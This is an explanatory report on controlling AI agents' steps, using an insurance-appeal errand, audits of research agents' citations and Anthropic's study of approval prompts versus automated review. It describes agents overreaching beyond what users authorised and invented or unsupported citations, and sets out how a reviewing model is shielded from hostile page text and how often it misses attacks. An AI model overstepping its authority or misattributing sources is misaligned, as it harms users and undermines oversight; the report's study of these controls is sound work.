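# Delegating work to AI agents: which steps need confirmation, explanation or logs, and which should stay unavailable

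## From a request to an action: the steps an agent takes and four ways to control them

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to finish a task. A step is one thing the agent does along the way, such as opening a page, drafting a letter or making a payment. People now give agents whole errands, in which the agent searches the web, compares what it finds and then sends messages, books, pays or files documents in the person's name. Each step raises the question of whether a person should approve it first, whether someone should get an explanation of it, whether a record is enough, or whether the agent should be unable to take it.

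Definitions of "agent" differ in detail. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and technology regulator, their common features are some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps toward a user's goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the work as a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, reads the result and adjusts the plan, repeating until it finishes or needs something from a person. In its example, an agent processing receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent does not have, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.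 If the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises the plan and continues.

The original request did not mention fetching the policy. Many of an agent's steps arise only during the work, so a person who approves the task at the start has not approved everything that follows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake in conversation usually remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or make an unintended transfer.

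How much an agent can do depends on more than the model. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to proceed. An agent that may search any file in any order but not change any has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

### One errand in six steps

Contesting a refused health insurance claim in the United States is a useful example because it takes reading, writing, paying and signing. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents AI as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that use AI themselves.

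The procedure has two stages. An insurer that refuses a claim must explain why in writing, and the patient then has 180 days to file an internal appeal, according to *Internal appeals*, a guide on the federal site HealthCare.gov. If the insurer refuses again, the patient has four months to request a review by an outside body. The insurer must by law accept the outcome, as *External Review*, on the same site, explains. A patient who hands the errand to an agent hands over roughly these steps:

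1. Find the sources. The agent opens the refusal letter, the insurance policy and the medical literature on the treatment.
2. Compare them. It sets the insurer's stated reason against the wording of the policy and the medical evidence.
3. Request records. It writes to the insurer for the claim file and to the doctor for records and a supporting letter.
4. Draft the appeal.
5. Pay the fee, if there is one. The federally run external review is free, and other reviews may cost up to $25.
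6. Submit the appeal with its attachments before the deadline.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an eleven-page appeal to UnitedHealthcare from September 2026, which a patient prepared with the AI-assisted service Claimable. The letter requests the complete claim file and notifies the insurer that it must preserve every internal record connected to the claim.

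### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four steps that a system can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each step can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate different steps to different levels. Older scales gave the whole system a single level.

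The patient's agent might therefore search and compare without supervision, offer two lines of argument for the patient to choose between, and submit the appeal only after the patient approves. The patient could also collect the papers and choose the argument, leaving the agent only to file the appeal. Most steps are easy to assign to a stage. Finding sources is gathering, comparing them is analysis, drafting involves choosing an argument, and paying and submitting carry out that choice. The request for records is harder to place because it gathers information by sending a letter to the insurer in the patient's name. A step's stage therefore does not determine how much control it needs.

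Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation first by how it affects the performance of the people involved, and second by how reliable the machine is and how serious bad outcomes would be. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing it. A patient who no longer reads the policy but must approve an appeal based on it has a new and arguably harder task, because she has to judge an argument without having seen the material behind it.

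### Four controls

A confirmation is a person's decision to allow a particular step before it happens, and an approval prompt is the message in which the agent asks for it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system built around agents, gives confirmation three functions: it interrupts the automatic chain before the outside effect occurs, lets the person compare the operation with what they wanted, and records who approved what. The prompt has to be specific for the person to make that comparison. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends naming the exact action and its key details instead of asking a general "are you sure". In the errand, the prompt would state the amount of the fee, who receives it and whether it is refundable.

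A confirmation records a person's decision, but people often approve without checking, and their approval does not supply missing information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, distinguishes asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") from asking for information ("Which of the two reports do you mean?"). If the patient has two refused claims and the agent does not know which one she means, a yes does not tell it which claim to act on.

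An explanation is an account of what a step does and why the agent or institution chose it, given to the person affected or responsible. It can come before the step, as part of the approval prompt. In one of IMDA's case studies, the coding agent CodeBuddy restates a dense database command in ordinary words before an engineer approves it, saying that the command will make a compressed copy and leave the original alone. An explanation can also come after the step, like the insurer's written reasons, which the patient can contest. But an explanation doesn't stop a step by itself, and it may be wrong. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

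A log is a record of what the agent did, which the system around it makes during the work and keeps for later checking. Most of the benefit comes when somebody needs to reconstruct an error or establish who authorised a payment. *Internal appeals* similarly advises patients to keep their own records, including the day, the time and the other person's name and title for every phone call. A log does not prevent errors on its own, protects people only if somebody reads it, and cannot reopen an appeal after a missed deadline, however complete it is.

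An unavailable step is one the agent cannot take, whatever the user says, because the product, the other party or the law rules it out. This control takes effect before the agent starts. IMDA advises companies to build such limits into the tools, especially for riskier actions, because a model may not follow a written instruction. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot change it. Limits can also be partial. The company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent with a cap on the monthly bank transfer, and its hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

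This control blocks the payment the patient needs as well as the mistaken one, so she has to make the payment herself. It also works only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can do whatever a person could do there, so removing its payment tool achieves little while the patient's card details are still saved in the browser.

### When to ask a person

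If every step required confirmation, the patient would have to answer prompts throughout the errand. Users can sort some steps in advance by setting standing permissions, which are rules that cover many later steps. Anthropic lets users set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. In a feature called Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan at once.

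Other systems sort the steps as they come up. In automated review, a second model checks each step and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. Escalation means handing a case to a person because it falls outside what the agent may settle. It does not require automated review, since an agent can escalate a case itself and fixed rules can trigger an alert without a second model. CodeBuddy's monitoring, for example, requires new approval for a command that looks suspicious, even if an engineer has already cleared that type of command for routine use.

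*Designing for Doubt* lists three conditions under which an agent should stop: it lacks information that only the user has, it cannot verify something it needs to know, or the next step has a high impact. The second condition applies when, for example, a payment page freezes just after the agent submits the fee. The agent cannot tell whether the money went through, and a second attempt may pay the fee twice, so it should check the status and hand over to the user if the check fails. The paper recommends defining high impact in a policy tied to particular tools, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording of the request. A reviewing model can also misjudge. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the human approver is unavailable or when no approval policy covers a new kind of action.

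An agent can also deal with an open point without asking about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an action is licensed if every relevant claim behind it meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object: the agent's observations settle it, the user has decided it or authorised the action as it stands, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. An action that fails this test overreaches. The paper cites an older rule from the law of human agents, under which someone who should notice that an instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act on it. With two refused claims, the agent could look for a claim number in the patient's message, ask her which claim she means, or start a draft for one and tell her which it chose. Telling her afterwards works for a draft, which can still be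 changed, but would not work for a letter the reviewer has already received.

### The properties that matter

Reversibility is therefore the natural property to start with. A step is reversible if someone can easily undo its effects. Pochampally gives the example of an instruction to clean up a folder, where a thumbnail can be restored for 30 days if it is moved to the Trash but not if it is permanently deleted. Payments can be harder to classify. PEHP's *Consent to Release Medical Records*, a request form from a health plan for public employees in Utah, requires a $25 payment with the request for external review. The plan refunds it only if the reviewer sides with the patient, so she cannot reverse the payment herself.

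Some steps affect other people. Sending a letter to the insurer does, but drafting it does not. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) calls steps like drafting advisory outputs and steps like sending externally committed actions. Steps that affect others are often irreversible, as with a sent email, but an agent can also move a shared meeting and then move it back. Some irreversible steps affect nobody else, such as destroying a private file that only the user has seen.

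The stakes of a step depend little on how small it looks. A single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, as Chen and colleagues note. In the errand, the fee is minor compared with the submission, which leads to a decision on the claim. According to CMS's *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage*, that decision binds both patient and insurer, apart from remedies such as a lawsuit. It also matters who bears the loss. When a recruiter's agent wrongly screens out an applicant, she is harmed by a delegation she had no part in, and the recruiter's confirmation does not substitute for hers.

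It also matters whether the reviewer can check the step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts a mathematical proof, which a machine can verify, with open-ended research, where checking takes a lot of effort and the person delegating must largely rely on trust. The patient can check the amount of a fee at a glance. She probably cannot tell whether the appeal describes a clinical trial correctly, but her doctor might, so part of the decision is whom to ask.

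Finally, a law or a role may require a particular person to take the step. The form that HHS, the federal health department, provides for external review normally requires the covered person's own signature. By signing, she attests that the information is true to the best of her knowledge and releases her medical records for a year. A guardian or an authorised representative can sign in some circumstances, and a representative who signs for a patient unable to do so must give written proof of authority. An agent with a browser might well be able to fill in the signature box, but that would not make the attestation hers. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with the work, and handing over an action may differ morally from taking advice about it.

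*AgenticOS* combines several of these properties into one rule. Agents may automatically take steps that are low-risk, reversible and auditable, but need explicit confirmation for steps that are high-risk, irreversible or create a real-world commitment. The rule is sensible for paying the fee but incomplete for submitting the appeal, because clicking "approve" does not replace the required signature. It is least helpful at the start of the errand, when the agent chooses and compares sources. This work is easy to redo and commits the patient to nothing, so the rule would let the agent proceed alone. But if the agent misreads a policy clause at that point, the error carries into the draft and then the submission, and the patient who approves the finished letter may have no way of seeing it.

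## Choosing sources: audits of research agents

A research agent searches for sources, reads them and writes up its findings. In the insurance appeal, it decides which policy clauses, guidelines and clinical trials the patient hears about. The finished text she receives has links but doesn't show where the agent could have chosen differently. Different systems choose very different sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands become visible in AI search, cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and its chatbot Gemini.

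### From the question to the cited page

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's work to three actions. A search returns a list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, a fetch retrieves the text of one page, and a stop ends the collecting. The agent selects sources at each step.

A research agent begins by turning the request into queries. Gemini splits a complex question into several smaller searches and combines the results, which Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* calls "fan-out". The user's wording can bias the answer. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", to nine AI search and research systems. Between 55% and 95% of the answers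 from the deep research modes, which search at length and write long reports, did not include points on both sides. A patient who asks for evidence in favour of her treatment may likewise get an appeal that does not address the studies her insurer relied on.

The agent then decides which results to open. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on snippets without opening the page, or stop before they have enough evidence. Some pages also block automated visitors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 7% and 17% of the links cited by three models returned an "access forbidden" code, mostly at academic publishers. An agent blocked this way may have to judge a medical article by its snippet.

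The agent leaves many of the pages it opens uncited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,000 logged answers from spring 2025 and found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. These omissions may be harmless, since pages often repeat one another, but the reader cannot tell whether an uncited page was redundant or contradicted the answer. A source's name can also affect whether an agent chooses it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines how agents favour some sources even when others satisfy the request equally well.

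Next the agent links claims to source pages, and when several agents share the work, citations can be dropped or point to the wrong source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through one research system. In one case, the coordinating agent paraphrased another agent's note and dropped its reference to a 1992 Berkshire shareholder letter. In another, the report credited a percentage to a document that does not contain it, when the figure had come from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article.

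When sources disagree, language models tend to favor governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't help much when a plausible page is wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this case with 100 tasks in which the agent has to piece together the answer from records. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right answer, but the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that names a different supplier.

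The accuracy of four otherwise strong models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped from 82% to 16%, although it had retrieved at least one of the true records in every task. It also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. The setup favours the false document, which states its answer directly, while the true answer is spread across several records. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 12 to 63. Agents seem to favour whichever page answers the question in a sentence. For the patient, that could be a website's summary of her insurance plan instead of the plan's own clauses.

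### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation can point to a page that does not exist, to a real page that does not support the claim, or to a page that supports the claim but is a poor choice of source.

Nonexistent pages are the easiest to detect. Rao and colleagues counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had never stored a copy. By this measure, ten models and agents invented 3% to 13% of their links. The two deep research agents invented 10.7% overall, against 4.8% for the chat models with search, but OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5%. In healthcare, 17% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open. Models also invent cases in court papers and references in research papers. Dead web links are easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link before the answer goes out, the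 share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

A working link is weak evidence that a source supports the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. Six of the models show the gap between links that work and sources that support the claim.

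| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let agents search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, their strict method applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was not intended to cover. An AI model also judged whether the claims were supported, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

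Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found a much lower figure in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims. Most of these unsupported claims were missing from the pages, while a cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The 11% is an upper bound, because the researchers could not read cited social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have covered, the rate would be about 5%. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas Onweller and colleagues required it from the page attached to the claim. Overviews are short summaries, so these results are weak evidence about long research reports.

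Products differ as much as methods do. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit run in August 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements were not supported by any listed source, compared with 97.5% in Perplexity's. The audit's AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.62), so the gap between these two products is more informative than either exact figure.

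Poor source choices are the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide what a better source would have been. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge this. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that they found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The sourcing category covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it mixes poor choices with unsupported claims.

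Xu and colleagues assessed the choice of sources separately by scoring the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the first page of the same search. Compared with only the top three results, the Overviews scored slightly lower, at 0.74 against 0.75. A credible site can still be the wrong source for a question. For example, a respected newspaper's guide to appeals is a poor substitute for the patient's own policy. Source quality was also largely unrelated to whether the sources supported the claims.

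The broadcasters' study found fewer problems than an earlier BBC round, although EBU (2025) still described the level of errors as high. Dead links have become rare in some systems, and Onweller and colleagues found one among 2,159 links from GPT-5.4. There is no such trend in how well sources support claims. In the same audit, GPT-5.4 did worse on this than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5. Models released since the spring of 2026 may do better, but a newer version alone is not a reason to skip the check.

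### Readers rarely open the cited pages

A visible citation protects the user only if someone follows it. In a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to Google result pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was an Overview and in 15% when there was none.

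The data are from March 2025, and the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links. They also did not assign who saw an Overview, so Overviews may not have caused the difference between 8% and 15%. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, which points to a causal effect.

People seem to click few references even when they want more than a quick fact. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, which gave them a reason to check the references. Even with the most-used system, the students clicked only about 12% of the references. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the browsing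 data.

People report checking more often than this. In a British survey by the Association of Online Publishers, 26% of users said they click on a chatbot's links to verify information, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 25% of AI users verify source from chatbots despite hallucinations*. Publishers have a stake in the subject, and a person who sometimes checks may still ignore most links. None of these studies followed people who were about to pay or sign something based on the answer. A patient facing a large bill may well read more carefully.

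### From one wrong claim to a missed deadline

Small error rates add up over a report. Suppose an agent's report makes ten claims, and the cited page correctly supports each one with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all ten are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

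0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So about two reports in three would contain at least one unsupported claim. The best model in the audit by Onweller and colleagues had a 77% support rate. At that rate, only about 7% of ten-claim reports would have every claim supported.

The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims on average, and the cited pages supported 89% of the claims. If errors were independent, about 22% of such Overviews would be fully supported, but 42% were. Part of the difference arises because Overviews vary in length and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. The rest suggests that errors cluster, with none in some answers and several in others. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to distrust the other claims in the same answer.

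The damage depends on which claim is wrong. Suppose the patient's insurer has rejected her internal appeal, and the agent reports that she has 180 days to request an external review. HealthCare.gov does list a 180-day deadline, but it applies to internal appeals, and the deadline for external review is four months. The agent uses the extra time to get a stronger letter from her doctor, drafts the request in the fifth month and asks her to approve a $25 fee. The approval prompt shows the correct amount and recipient, so she approves. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the deadline was wrong or that she may already have lost her right to the review.

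A wrong claim can do similar harm in a letter. If the agent cites a clinical trial for a condition the trial did not study, the patient sends the error to her insurer under her own name, and a reviewer who looks it up may doubt the rest of the appeal.

### Which control fits

There are good reasons to let the agent choose its sources freely, besides the ease of redoing a search. An agent can read far more than the patient could, including useful pages that she would not have found. Almost 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of search results, and these scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did. Overviews also relied much less on social media and similar platforms, which made up 14% of their citations but half of the first-page links. In health, the cited pages supported about 95% of claims. These audits also do not compare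 the agents with an ordinary person doing the same research in an evening, who would make mistakes too.

Asking the patient to confirm each page would remove much of this benefit and add little safety. *DeepTRACE* found that an average answer from GPT-5's deep research mode listed 18 sources and contained about 142 statements. If she had to approve each page before the agent opened it, she would be judging it by its title and a snippet, and agents themselves make mistakes when they choose pages this way.

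She doesn't have to watch a log while the agent works. It should contain the queries, the pages the agent opened, the ones it rejected and those it could not reach. Strauss and colleagues recommend that providers disclose a standard record of every search step, and their data show why the system around the model has to keep it. The logs for OpenAI's GPT-4o listed almost exactly the pages it cited, which they attribute to the provider trimming the list, and 7% of its citations did not appear in the log at all. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that even a full list of actions is not enough, because each key claim needs a link to the specific evidence for it, with contradictions left visible. In the supplier task, such a log would show the true delivery records next to the false summary.

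Asking the agent why it chose a source is worthwhile when sources conflict. An answer like "I used the plan document because the website summary is from last year" gives the patient a claim she can check. Giving a reason for every source would only lengthen a report she already doesn't read in full.

For medical and legal questions, the product can restrict the agent to a list of approved sources and make all other pages unavailable. For the appeal, the agent could take deadlines only from the refusal letter and official sites, and medical evidence only from published studies and guidelines. This addresses poor choices of source and keeps out many misleading pages, but it also excludes some good ones. It would not have prevented the mistake about the 180 days, which came from an official site. A source that looks authoritative can also be false. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer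 about as often from an official-looking audit report as from a trade review, in 83% and 84% of the tasks it had solved without the false document. It still adopted the false answer from an anonymous forum post in 54% of them.

The most useful control is therefore to check the few claims on which an action depends. If the external review request rests on three claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 0.73, again assuming independence. Checking them means reading three passages instead of a whole report. The agent can do part of this checking itself if its instructions are precise. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4 from 12 correct answers out of 100 to 28, while an instruction that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67. The second instruction was written with the trap in mind, so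 the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Given all the records directly, along with the false summary, the model answered 91 tasks correctly.

For the appeal, this means the agent gets the full policy and the refusal letter at the start, and shows the patient the exact passage behind each decisive claim before drafting the request. She can check the deadline herself, and her doctor can check the trial. The agent should not be the only one to decide which claims are decisive, because it may overlook the one it got wrong. Most appeals depend on the deadline, the recipient, the fee, the insurer's stated reason and the evidence against it, so the product's designers can put these on a fixed list in advance.

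## Approving single steps: a test of 1,053 people in 2026

Once the patient's agent has its sources, it takes steps that affect other people, such as writing to the insurer, paying the fee and submitting the appeal. An approval prompt before each step protects her only if she would stop a bad one. Anthropic tested how often people stop bad steps in Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares their decisions with automated review by a second model, a setting called auto mode.

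### The swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while automated review stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat.

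Anthropic also reports that the model stopped 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester stopped 6 that the model allowed. The other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the model could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. The person adds so little partly because people stopped only 5% of the commands the model let through, compared with 15% of those it stopped. That 5% is six commands, which is too few for a precise rate, but there is no sign in them that people notice a different kind of danger.

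The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. Some of the fall could have another cause, since faster testers reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why people missed about five in six dangerous commands early on.

### Prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. The gap suggests that they engage more with a question about the direction of the work than with one about a single command. It doesn't measure their attention to danger, since people may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

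Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. A product that asks about everything can therefore end up with users who see no approval prompts.

Evidence from outside the company is similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful in practice. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is hard to reconcile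 with the testers' approval of 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

To compare manual approval with automated review in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so the two groups of users may have differed in their work and experience. The percentages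 also apply only to flagged sessions, which are a small and unusual part of all use.

Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models are harder to observe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call from its context and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. A human "in the loop" may also have done much less than approve the step. If the 0.8% is roughly right, a product that asked for confirmation only before irreversible steps would do so about once every 125 tool calls.

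In the same analysis, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that legally requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if there were no such requirement, but its later experiment supports the conclusion for routine prompts. Interrupting the agent is a weaker safeguard for steps that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, because the interruption may come too late.

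### How automated review sorts steps

According to Anthropic, auto mode first applies standing permissions, but it suspends any that would let almost every command through. Most steps that only read information, and most edits to files in the user's working folder, then go ahead without review. The second model reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and connections to outside services.

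The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations or the contents of the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's arguments could otherwise lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and that hostile text on a page could influence it. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the agent tries to delete a particular job, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

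Most of the reviewer's rules concern steps that destroy something, send data outside or affect shared systems. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action, but a general request is not enough. According to Anthropic, asking the agent to "clean up" a project does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Other blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. For example, the agent cannot send confidential data to an outside service while auto mode is on, so the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

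When the reviewer blocks a step, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action does not run. Because only blocks trigger this escalation, a harmful step that the reviewer wrongly allows never reaches a person. Users can set an "ask" rule for steps they want to decide themselves, such as publishing code, and leave the rest to the reviewer.

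Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22 it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week, so automated review no longer affects only programmers.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells both the agent and the review that replaces the prompts, and fewer interruptions let the agent do more work. The company reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The outside vendor and the blind design remove some sources of bias, but the experiment is still the company's own. The software developer Simon Willison responded the next day in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that people stop reading repeated prompts and that automated review is better than constant clicking. He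 also points out that the model missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which in effect makes the dangerous steps unavailable.

The testers also had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more closely, so 13.6% may well understate the share of dangerous commands people stop at work. Developers would still have to stop more than six times as many as the testers did to match the model. A patient reviewing her own appeal differs even more from the testers. She cares about the result and might see five prompts instead of fifty, so neither the average rate nor the rate for late prompts should be applied directly to her.

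Another limit of the test is that its dangers were obvious, so a reviewer needed little context to recognise them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling the user's old jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Many of these were file edits that skip the reviewing model by design, but the model also allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review. Because the requests placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, these rates do not describe ordinary use, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing them with Anthropic's figures.

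*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness, which is that the text of a command may not show what it does. The same clean-up command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it calls. On 682 tasks with a built-in risk, an agent caused harm in 19.7% with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode, although this test used another company's model as the reviewer. When a reviewer in the same product could see the effects of each command in a sealed trial run, the rate fell to 10.0%. Neither study asked people to review the same steps, so they do not show that a person would have done better. In the ambiguous cases, though, the user often knows which job is hers, so asking her could help.

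Anthropic has published several miss rates of its own, and they vary with the test:

| What the reviewer had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday overreach, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague or earlier approval as consent to the action. Part of the miss rate comes from a design choice, because automated review, like asking a person for approval, involves a trade-off between safety and interruption. A fast first check missed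 only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reduces these false alarms to 0.4% but lets more harmful actions through.

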